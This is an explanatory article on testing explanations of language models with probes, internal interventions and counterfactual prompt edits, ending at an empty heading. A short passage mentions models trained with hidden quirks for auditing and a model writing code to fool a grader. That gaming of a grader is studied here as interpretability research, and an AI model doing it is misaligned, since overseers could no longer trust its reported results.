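# Testing Explanations of AI Models with Counterfactuals and Causal Probes

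## What a model explanation claims and how it can mislead

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next or filling a gap. An explanation of such a model is a claim about why it behaves as it does. People look for explanations to learn how a model will behave on untested inputs, or whether it reached a right answer for a bad reason.

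The people who run a network can print every number and repeat every multiplication, but a post from the Stanford AI Lab argues that walking through this arithmetic does not answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. A useful explanation has to leave out nearly all of the arithmetic and keep the part that matters, so it can mislead if its writer keeps the wrong part.

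A model that has to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are" should choose "are", because the verb must agree with the plural subject, "keys". The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb. *Under the Hood* (2018), a study of how networks track agreement, calls such an intervening noun an attractor. Researchers have tested models on sentences like this for years. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), for example, uses "The farmers near the clerk know many people" and counts a success only when the model also gets the version with a singular subject right. Otherwise, a model that always preferred the plural verb would get half the items right. By 2023, language models were generally good at the task, though their accuracy still varied with the particular nouns and verbs, according to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023).

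Suppose the model answers "are". Here are three explanations of its choice.

- About the input: the verb form follows the subject, "keys", and ignores "cabinet".
- About a representation: somewhere inside the network, the numbers it computes encode that the subject is plural.
- About a mechanism: a later layer reads that encoding and raises the score of "are" above the score of "is".

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) draws a similar division between methods that study inputs and outputs, methods that look for concepts inside the network and methods that try to recover the computation itself. All three explanations could be true together, but evidence for one does not by itself support the next. A model might make verbs agree with their subjects by storing which verb forms go with which nouns, without any general encoding of grammatical number. It might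 also encode number where no later layer uses it.

Even the first explanation goes well beyond what the single answer "are" shows. That answer counts against the idea that the model copies the number of the nearest noun, but the model would also answer "are" if it copied the number of the first noun. We would need a sentence such as "Near the keys, the cabinet is" to tell this rule from the real one.

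### Layers, positions and scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a position. Each position starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. The model then revises these vectors in a fixed series of steps called layers. An operation called attention lets each position draw on the vectors at other positions, so information about "keys" can reach the position where the verb belongs. The vector at one layer and one position is a representation, also called an internal state or an activation.

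The agreement experiments below used BERT, a small model from 2018 that fills in a masked word using the text on both sides. Its standard version has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector. For the five words of the example and the gap after them, it produces 72 representations, which contain about 55,000 numbers in total.

After the last layer the model computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, the word's logit. A standard function called the softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. The total is the same for "is" and "are", so it cancels when one compares the two words. Writing z for a logit and P for a probability,

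logit difference = z(are) − z(is) = ln [P(are) / P(is)]

If the two logits are 6 and 4, the difference is 2, and "are" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "is". A difference of zero means the two words are equally probable, and a negative difference means "is" is more probable. The difference can reveal effects that a count of right answers misses. If a change to the network cuts it from 2 to 0.5, the answer is still "are", but by a much smaller margin.

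### Why a correlation is not enough

The obvious way to check the second explanation is to look for number inside the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a representation. The recipe in Huang, in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a set of lecture slides, runs as follows: guess which concept matters, collect inputs labelled for that concept, train the classifier on representations from one location, and measure its accuracy on inputs it has not seen. A linear probe for number has the form

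P(singular) = σ(θ · r + b)

where r is the representation, θ a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

High probe accuracy shows that number can be recovered from r, but not that the model uses it. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that a linear probe could recover a noun's number from BERT almost perfectly at every layer. They then erased the information the probe had found and tested whether BERT still chose the right verb. Erasing number at the subject noun made BERT worse at this up to the eighth layer, but had no such effect in later layers. In the last four layers, the probe can therefore still recover number at the noun, even though BERT no longer needs it there to choose the verb. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it,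 and spurious if only the probe does.

A spurious encoding can arise because the word "keys" affects both the states at its own position and the verb. The states and the verb will therefore correlate whether or not the states lie on the path from noun to verb. In a position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the general point using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question, arguing that a probe, however accurate, can provide evidence only about the lowest level, association.

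A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), researchers filled a BERT network with random weights and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. A simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive, even though the network had no mechanism for judging films. Presumably enough information about the original words survives the random computation for the probe to use.

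### What an intervention adds

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or internal state, made to see what else changes. To test whether BERT uses a particular state, a researcher keeps the sentence unchanged, overwrites that state to encode a singular subject, runs the remaining layers, and compares the logit difference before and after. If the choice of verb depends on the number encoded there, the difference should fall, and it should turn negative if the dependence is strong enough. If nothing downstream depends on that number, the difference stays near its old value, although the probe could be equally accurate in both cases.

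The size of the change matters as well as its direction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a preprint, asks that an explanation yield a predicted change in the logit before anyone runs the altered network, and that

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

for some tolerance ξ. An explanation that predicts only that something will happen is much easier to satisfy.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, ran the experiment on BERT. They found a few directions in the representations that separate singular subjects from plural ones, and moved the states to the opposite side. They then recorded whether "is" or "are" was more probable, which gives the sign of the logit difference. Accuracy near 50% would mean that the edit had removed the number information, while accuracy near zero would mean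 that the edit had reversed it. BERT chose correctly 91.7% of the time before the edit, and wrongly 84.6% of the time after an edit to all positions at layer 8. This is strong evidence for the second explanation, at least for BERT and for sentences built like "The author that the teachers admire is happy".

The result may not carry over directly to the keys and the cabinet, because Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, found two distinct mechanisms for agreement, depending on the structure of the sentence. The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. When Hao and Linzen edited layer 8 at the subject's position alone, accuracy fell only to 57.5%. By layer 12 the encoding that mattered was at the verb's position, and an edit based on that position lowered accuracy to 7.6%. In sentences such as "The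 author that admires the teachers is happy", where a second verb also reveals the subject's number, editing the subject's position had no effect, because the information had spread to other positions. A researcher who tried only that edit might have concluded that BERT does not use an encoding of number. An intervention that has no effect shows that the behaviour did not depend on that state in that run, with everything else in place, but it shows little about whether the model uses the property somewhere else.

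Testing the third explanation requires a separate intervention. Lasri and colleagues blocked attention between positions to see how grammatical number gets from the noun to the verb. Stopping the verb's position from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by only about 10%, whereas stopping every position from doing so lowered it by up to about 40%. So the simplest explanation, that number passes directly from the noun to a later layer at the verb's position, describes at best a small part of what happens in BERT. Much of the information travels through other words.

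The same logic applies to larger models and to topics other than grammar. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in the preprint *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers' analysis suggested that the network first represents Texas and then arrives at "Austin". When they suppressed the internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part in the original answer, the swap should not have changed it in this way.

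### Faithfulness, plausibility and illusions of understanding

When asked why it wrote "are", a chatbot may well reply that the subject, "keys", is plural. That is correct grammar, but the reply would sound just as plausible if the model had only matched the verb to the first noun in the sentence.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what produces the model's behaviour. They argue that human evaluation measures plausibility and should not be used to measure faithfulness, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They give the worrying example of a court that uses a model to predict reoffending. A judge who believes an unfaithful explanation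 will act on it, and the more plausible it is, the less likely anyone is to find the error.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting is unrelated to how the model works.

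Faithfulness is also different from correctness. If the model had written "is" because "cabinet" was the nearest noun, then "it matched the verb to the nearest noun" would be a faithful explanation of a mistake. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a more troublesome case, citing evidence that people often find a model's explanation of its answer persuasive when the answer is wrong.

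Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or range of inputs. That seems right, but it leaves open how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that researchers can only use proxies for faithfulness, which rest on different assumptions and can give results that vary across tasks and models.

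An illusion of understanding occurs when someone's confidence in an explanation exceeds what its evidence supports or what it lets them correctly predict. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, treat such illusions as errors about one's own understanding. One source is that people tend to overrate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to write out how it works. Experiments summarised in *Understanding, fast and shallow* found this with everyday objects such as zippers.

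The other source is a test that a wrong explanation can pass. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount a case from the 1690s, when somebody asked Isaac Newton which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but then gave a verbal reason for it that would have produced wrong answers on slight variants of the problem. Anyone who checked the reason against only the original question would have accepted it, even if they were modest about their own understanding.

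Šekrst and Geld examine a method that translates a language model's internal state into English and then back into a state. The translation counts as successful if the second state resembles the first. Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a state while misdescribing what the state does. The number probe has the same weakness at BERT's last layers, where it scores almost perfectly even though the explanation it supports is false there.

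### The order of work

The first step is to state the claim before seeing any results. For the second explanation, that means naming the layer and position, predicting which way the logit difference should move and roughly how far, and specifying what result would count against the explanation. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, or recording predictions in advance, as a way to expose illusions in science generally. It suits this work well because there are so many places to look in a network that something will nearly always fit the explanation afterwards.

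The next step is to change the input, which takes little compute and needs no access to the network's internals. If the model makes the verb agree with the subject, replacing "keys" with "key" should turn the logit difference negative, and replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets" should leave it about the same. An explanation about the input is wrong if it fails this test, but even if it passes, we still don't know what happens inside the network. Testing that requires changing the internal state, either by editing the grammatical number it encodes or by copying in the corresponding state from a run on "The key near the cabinet".

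A success at this stage can be misleading. The edit may have put the network into a state that no ordinary sentence produces, or changed the answer by a route the explanation doesn't mention. A search over enough possible edits might also have found one that would work even in a random network. Checking for these false passes is separate from the original test. The last check is whether people who have seen the explanation predict the model's choices on new sentences, including its mistakes, better than people who haven't.

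## Changing the prompt and measuring the behaviour

For "The keys near the cabinet", running the model once on each version of the sentence is enough, because each run gives the exact probabilities of "is" and "are". But most of the behaviour that people want explained involves more than a choice between two words. A chatbot writes its reply by drawing one word after another at random from its probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to a mistake in one reply and not in the next. To learn whether an edit to the prompt matters, a researcher has to draw many replies to each version and compare how often the mistake occurs.

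In an example from *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a preprint from August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues had Google's model Gemma-3-27B explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds the result down and adds min. When max is 10 and min is 2, the multiplication and rounding give a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanations usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

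One might suspect that the names "max" and "min" misled it. The test of that suspicion has five steps:

1. Turn the behaviour into a yes/no question that a single reply can answer, here whether the reply puts the top of the range at or near max. Keep the wording of the question fixed from then on.
2. Draw a batch of replies to the original prompt and count the yeses.
3. Name the suspected cause, write an edit that changes only that, and predict the result.
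4. Draw a batch of the same size from the edited prompt, with the same settings, and compare the two rates.
5. Repeat the last two steps with edits aimed at rival causes.

The edit in this case renamed the parameters "a" and "b" but did not change the arithmetic. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 replies to the edited one.

### Intervals for rates and differences

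The two rates are 86.7% and 3.3%, so the edit lowered the error rate by 83.3 percentage points. Another 30 replies would give slightly different numbers, and a 95% interval indicates how different. For a rate p measured on n replies, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 70% to 95% for the original prompt and 1% to 17% for the edited one. The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rates near 0 or 100%. For example, it gives a lower limit below zero for 1 in 30.

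Newcombe's method combines the two intervals into one for the difference. Write d for the difference between the original rate p₁ and the edited rate p₂, and l and u for the lower and upper limits of each. Then

lower limit = d − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²]

upper limit = d + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²]

For the renamed parameters the interval runs from 62 to 92 points, which rules out luck in the sampling as an explanation.

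Thirty replies are plenty to detect an effect of that size but far too few to detect a small one. If an edit lowered a rate from 15 in 30 to 11 in 30, the measured fall would be 13 points, but the interval would run from a rise of 11 points to a fall of 36. Narrowing the interval takes many more replies. At a measured rate of 50%, it is 24% to 76% with 10 replies, 33% to 67% with 30, and 41% to 59% with 120.

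### What the rival edits add

Renaming both parameters shows that something about the names matters, and the other edits in the same investigation narrow down what it is. Karvonen and colleagues report the results as percentages, and the counts and intervals below are calculated from those.

| Version of the prompt | Wrong range, out of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| max and min (original) | 26 | 70–95% |
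| a and b | 1 | 1–17% |
| a and min | 5 | 7–34% |
| max and offset | 2 | 2–21% |
| multiplier and offset | 3 | 3–26% |
| range and offset | 6 | 10–37% |
| upper and lower | 17 | 39–73% |
| original names, function shown without the rest of the script | 28 | 79–98% |
| original names, with a comment explaining what each does | 22 | 56–86% |
| original names, with a request to find bugs | 13 | 27–61% |

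The error seems to depend on a pair of names that together suggest the two ends of a range, such as "max" and "min". "Upper" and "lower" also produce it more than half the time, and it is just as common when the rest of the script is removed. Replacing either name, as in "max and offset" or "a and min", removes most of the errors, so a researcher who had tried only one of these replacements might have blamed the single word it removed.

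The investigation also considered whether Gemma was avoiding mentioning a bug in order to seem helpful. It rejected this explanation because the error persisted when the prompt included a request to find bugs. That rejection seems too strong, because the request halved the number of errors (the interval for the fall is 19 to 61 points). The request clearly has an effect, even if the proposed explanation is wrong.

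These edits don't reveal the mechanism. Gemma may have been trained on many functions that do return a number between min and max, and may be repeating the usual description of them. It may instead compute the right range somewhere in the network and lose it when it writes the summary. Both accounts predict every row of the table about equally well. Of the three kinds of explanation described earlier, this is the one about the input, and Karvonen and colleagues claim no more than that for any of their explanations.

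### Measuring the effect of a concept

The table also concerns only one script. Measuring how much something matters to a model in general requires many pairs of texts that differ only in that respect. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built the first large collection of such pairs for language models in *CEBaB*. They took 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them so that one aspect of the meal changed (the food, service, ambience or noise) and everything else stayed the same. For example, a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained about the waiter might be rewritten to complain about the lobster too. The final collection contains 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

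If N(x) is the model's output on a review x, and x′ is the same review with concept C changed from c to c′, then

effect on one review = N(x′) − N(x)

and the average over all such pairs estimates the effect of the concept. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT to predict a review's star rating. Changing the food from bad to good raised its prediction by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84 stars by which the change raised human ratings. Changing the service raised BERT's prediction by 1.42 stars but human ratings by only 0.98. BERT therefore gave service too much weight, perhaps because good service and good food tend to go together in real reviews.

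They used the measured effects to grade methods meant to explain such models. Each method estimated the effect of a change without access to the rewritten review, and its error was the distance between its estimate and the measured effect. A crude baseline did best. It finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output on that review. Only two of the published methods matched it on any measure.

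A rewritten review is still a guess at what the diner would have written after a different meal. Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations* that nobody ever observes the real alternative. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid the guess in *LIBERTy*, a preprint, by constructing the whole process that produces the texts. They specify which concepts influence which others, for example in a job applicant's CV, and a language model then writes the text from the concepts, a template and a persona. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, update everything that depends on it, keep every random choice the same, and run the language model again.

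This yields an exact effect, although for synthetic texts. The effect includes the indirect consequences of the change, unlike the effect of an edit that holds everything else fixed. In these experiments, GPT-4o's predictions hardly moved when demographic concepts changed. Toker and colleagues suggest this may be a result of OpenAI's later training of the model.

### Counterfactual simulatability

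Besides measuring how a model responds to changed inputs, researchers can measure how well an explanation helps an observer predict those responses. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability and proposes a way to measure it. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. An observer who believes the explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, the explanation was wrong about birds and also misled the observer about the model.

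The test begins with a question, the model's answer and its explanation. A language model writes related questions, ten for each explanation in one of the two tasks. An observer then works out from the explanation what the model should answer to each, or decides that the explanation does not settle it. Questions of the latter kind drop out. Over the remaining set,

precision = questions where the inferred answer matches the model's actual answer / all questions in the set

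generality = 1 − average similarity between two questions in the set

If the explanation implies an answer to eight of ten questions and the model gives the implied answer to six of those eight, precision is 6/8, or 75%. Chen and colleagues use three measures of how similar two questions are. One divides the number of words the questions share by the number of different words in the pair, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. An explanation that implies answers only to near-copies of one question will have low generality, even if its precision is high.

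True and sensible explanations can still fail this test. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. Its explanation was that most people in Morocco are Muslim, so pork is uncommon. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. On yes/no questions that require combining several facts, the precision of the explanations was 81% to 84% for GPT-4 and about 77% for GPT-3.5, compared with about 50% for guessing.

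People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), although different raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388. This is good evidence for Jacovi and Goldberg's view that asking people whether an explanation convinces them does not show whether it is faithful.

Precision has a weakness, which is that an observer could often predict the answer without any explanation. Chen and colleagues did check that explanations affect the score. When they forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But that shows only that a bad explanation can do harm. A preprint from June 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), uses a more direct comparison. A predictor first sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and guesses what the model will say. It then guesses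 again with the explanation added, and

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An explanation with 80% precision has an uplift of zero if the predictor was already right 80% of the time.

### CHIVE

In most tests of this kind, researchers have planted hints in the prompt so that they knew the likely cause in advance. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planned. The Gemma example comes from their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

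The pipeline has four steps. It first draws 30 replies to each of many prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, then reads the replies and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. Next, an agent running on the same model carries out 5 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt, draws another 30 replies, and has a second model answer the fixed yes/no question about every reply. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. A full investigation costs one or two dollars.

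The agent finds varied causes. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the agent changed this to "I love being accepted". In another case, a model with visible reasoning had to choose two shows from a list of 14. With *Phineas and Ferb* first on the list, the model chose it in all 30 replies, giving the show's popularity as a reason. With the show last, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

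The written explanations are often persuasive, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured outcomes for scoring. Each investigation produces up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a particular behaviour by at least 30 points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discard claims that fall in between.

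The gap only partly allows for sampling error. A fall from 20 in 30 to 5 in 30 just qualifies as true, and its interval is 25 to 67 points. A claim can be labelled "false" even if the edit had some effect, as with the earlier fall from 15 to 11. The false claims are hard to dismiss at a glance because each began as a hypothesis that the investigating agent thought worth testing.

### Tools that read internal states

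The first use of these claims was to test interpretability tools. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a description of the edit, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's internal states. There were three such tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal states.
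- A natural-language autoencoder, the method that Šekrst and Geld criticise, turns an internal state into a description in English.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks a state into a small number of active features, each with a short text label. Whether such labels are accurate needs tests of its own.

The main score was the AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

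| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The natural-language autoencoder's output tended to make Opus predict that the edit would do nothing, a shift that the AUROC doesn't show. As a result, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Its overall accuracy was roughly 73% without the tool and 72% with it.

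The result held when Karvonen and colleagues changed the number of tool calls and the number of positions each call covered, had another model improve the instructions overnight, and repeated the test on a second target model, Qwen3-8B. The finding is also more credible because the researchers have a stake in the tools. All four helped develop activation oracles, and three worked on the natural-language autoencoder.

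The main reason they give is that a tool's output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. The feature and the behaviour were already visible in the conversation, so the predictor needed evidence about the causal link. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that link for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the predictions made from the conversation raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

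The autoencoder's descriptions improved the predictor's answer in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to stop the compiler optimising it. Asked whether Gemma would say the same without the surrounding code, the predictor at first predicted it probably would not. It correctly reversed this prediction after seeing the autoencoder's descriptions, which repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but not the surrounding code. In the second case, Gemma requested data on a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never named. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it was a default value for an unrelated tool. The autoencoder produced text about famous streamers, which led the predictor to conclude, wrongly, that changing the default would make no difference.

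These tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a hidden quirk into a model and an investigator had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues think such training leaves a conspicuous trace, a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. In ordinary behaviour the cause is usually already in the prompt, so no concept stands out in this way.

The rules of the test partly determine how much the failure counts against the tools. The predictor could read internal states but not alter them, because a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment, and one that could edit the internal states would come close to doing so. The result therefore doesn't apply to activation patching or steering. Some outcomes may also be impossible to predict without running the edit, so it is unclear how high any read-only tool could score. The missing causal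 information may be in the network's weights, which none of the three tools examines.

The behaviours were also fairly simple, mostly coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses the same tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. They don't find this very reassuring. A statement that a model "viewed" a forbidden action as legitimate matters mostly because it implies a counterfactual claim, that the model would otherwise have refrained. They recommend treating causal conclusions from the tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on claims that researchers can check.

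Defenders of the tools often say that their real use is to suggest hypotheses for experiments to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had supplied the explanation. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five guesses at the explanation. In every case, the published explanation was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that good hypotheses are easy to generate and that identifying the right one is harder.

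### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used the claims as training data. They showed a model its own conversation, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to give the answer that matched the measurements. They did this with Qwen3-8B, on about 37,000 claims, and with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, on about 40,000.

Both models became much better at predicting the results of edits in investigations they had not trained on, including some built from a different kind of conversation. Their AUROC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's from reading the same conversations. They also improved on prompts with planted hints, which the training had not included. Before training, the small model almost always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. After training, on prompts where the user had stated an opinion, it predicted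 a change in 82% of the cases where removing the hint did change its answer and 9% of the cases where it did not. The large model still predicted changes far too rarely. On the same kind of prompt, it predicted only 11% of the changes that did occur, although it ranked true cases above false ones much better than that figure suggests.

A control experiment by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that this comes from learning general facts about how the target model behaves, which another model can learn equally well, rather than from self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical claims about Qwen, and then both on identical claims about Llama. A model that could consult its own internal state should predict itself better than the other model could, but neither did.

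Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific edits and results that were often wrong. Asking a trained model what an edit would do can't yet replace making the edit and counting the results.

### How edits go wrong

An edit can change more than its author intended. Renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" removes the suggestion of a range, but it also replaces words with single letters. The version with "multiplier" and "offset" helps separate these two changes, because those names are long and meaningful but still produce few errors. The problem is harder to avoid in longer texts. Abraham and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often had to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect of it. For CHIVE, a model that did not know the results described how the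 prompts in each pair differed and flagged pairs that differed in several ways. This check removed about 10% of the claims.

The edited text may also be unnatural. Deleting "keys" from the example sentence leaves "The near the cabinet", and if the model then predicts a different verb, the broken grammar could be the reason. *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work* (Serrano, 2024) examines whether comparisons of explanation methods depend on how ordinary the test sentences are. It measures ordinariness with perplexity, which is higher for text the model assigns a lower probability. Researchers can also use perplexity to check an edit. If the edited prompt has a much higher perplexity than the original, it needs rewriting, or at least a control edit that is equally odd but leaves the suspected cause in place.

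Some behaviour is so unstable that almost any edit will change it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. A researcher who deleted one sentence and saw the name change could easily conclude that the sentence had determined the name. To guard against this mistake, researchers can reword the prompt several times without touching the suspected cause and measure how much the rate of the behaviour changes. CHIVE has a similar safeguard. A second agent receives only a description of the edit, writes its own version and repeats the experiment. About one claim in ten failed to reproduce.

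The remaining danger is trying many edits and reporting only the one that seemed to work. Suppose a behaviour occurs half the time and no edit affects it. With 10 replies per version, two batches will differ by 50 points or more about 4% of the time, so a researcher who tries eight edits has up to a one-in-three chance of seeing a gap that large. With 30 replies per version and 15 edits, the chance is about 0.2%. A strict threshold and a decent sample therefore make it unlikely that random variation in the replies will be mistaken for an effect.

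They do not account for how the researcher chose the behaviour or the wording of the edit. CHIVE, for instance, flags a behaviour because it is common in the first 30 replies and then uses those same replies as the baseline, which probably makes some baselines slightly too high. Sampling new replies to both versions of the prompt would correct this. Testing the explanation on prompts that played no part in finding it is better still. If pairs of names that suggest a range mislead Gemma, it should make the same mistake about other functions whose parameters have such names, and it should make no mistake when the function does return a number between min and max.

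## Testing the reasons a model gives for its own answers

The edits to Gemma's prompt tested a researcher's explanation of the model. The same method can test a chatbot's explanations of its own answers. A researcher changes the input, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the explanation accounts for the change. The chatbot may write its explanation after the answer, or before it as a chain of thought (written reasoning that leads up to the answer).

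### The Counterfactual Test

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced the Counterfactual Test in 2023. It needs a task with a fixed set of answers. In one common task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first (entailment), may be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). In *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), Siegel, Camburu and colleagues ran the test on Meta's Llama 2 models. One of their examples pairs "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" with "The horses are scrawny".

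The researcher first records the model's answer. A program then inserts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb, and the model answers again and explains its new answer. If the answer has changed, the inserted word must have mattered, so the program searches the explanation for it. In one example, the largest Llama 2 first answered "neutral". When the program changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", the model switched to "contradiction" and explained that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. This explanation passes because it mentions the inserted word. The score is the share of changed answers whose explanations leave out the inserted word, so lower is better.

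A model could get a perfect score on this test by copying the whole input as its explanation, since the copy would always contain the inserted word. But the copy wouldn't show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues also object that the test measures only whether the top answer changes. A word that moved an answer's probability from 49% to 51% would count, but one that moved it from 1% to 49% would not.

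### The Correlational Counterfactual Test

To fix both problems, Siegel and colleagues use every insertion, whether or not the answer changes, and measure how far it moved the model's probabilities. Their measure is the total variation distance, or TVD:

TVD = ½ × sum over all answers of |probability before − probability after|

When the program inserted "joyous", the probability of "neutral" fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%, and "entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The TVD is half the sum of these changes, (70.1 + 70.8) / 2, which is about 70 points, or 0.70.

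The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) is the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If m is the share of insertions that the explanations mention, and SD is the standard deviation of all the TVDs,

CCT = (mean TVD when mentioned − mean TVD when not) / SD × √(m(1 − m))

The result lies between −1 and 1. At zero, a mention gives the reader no information about how much the word mattered.

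These are five of the insertions that Siegel and colleagues list for the largest Llama 2:

| Inserted word | Answer | TVD | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeout ("a takeout person") | entailment, then neutral | 0.92 | yes |
| joyous ("four joyous horses") | neutral, then contradiction | 0.70 | yes |
| gloriously ("gloriously playing") | contradiction both times | 0.21 | yes |
| corrupt ("a corrupt father") | neutral both times | 0.07 | no |
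| badly ("a dog badly eats") | contradiction both times | 0.02 | yes |

The Counterfactual Test counts only "takeout" and "joyous". The explanations mention both, so Llama's score is perfect. The CCT for the same five insertions is only 0.44, mainly because an explanation also mentions "badly", which had almost no effect. If the explanations had mentioned only "takeout" and "joyous", the CCT would have been 0.97. If Llama had copied out the input every time, all five words would have counted as mentioned and the correlation would have been undefined. The Counterfactual Test gives a perfect score in all three cases.

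The tests disagree on full datasets as well as in the five-insertion illustration. When the largest Llama 2 answered multiple-choice questions about common sense, its explanations left out the decisive word 24% of the time, compared with 29% for the sentence pairs, so by that measure it was more faithful on the questions. By CCT it was less faithful on the questions, scoring 0.08 compared with 0.41 on the sentence pairs. Its explanations for the questions tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer.

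### Results on newer models

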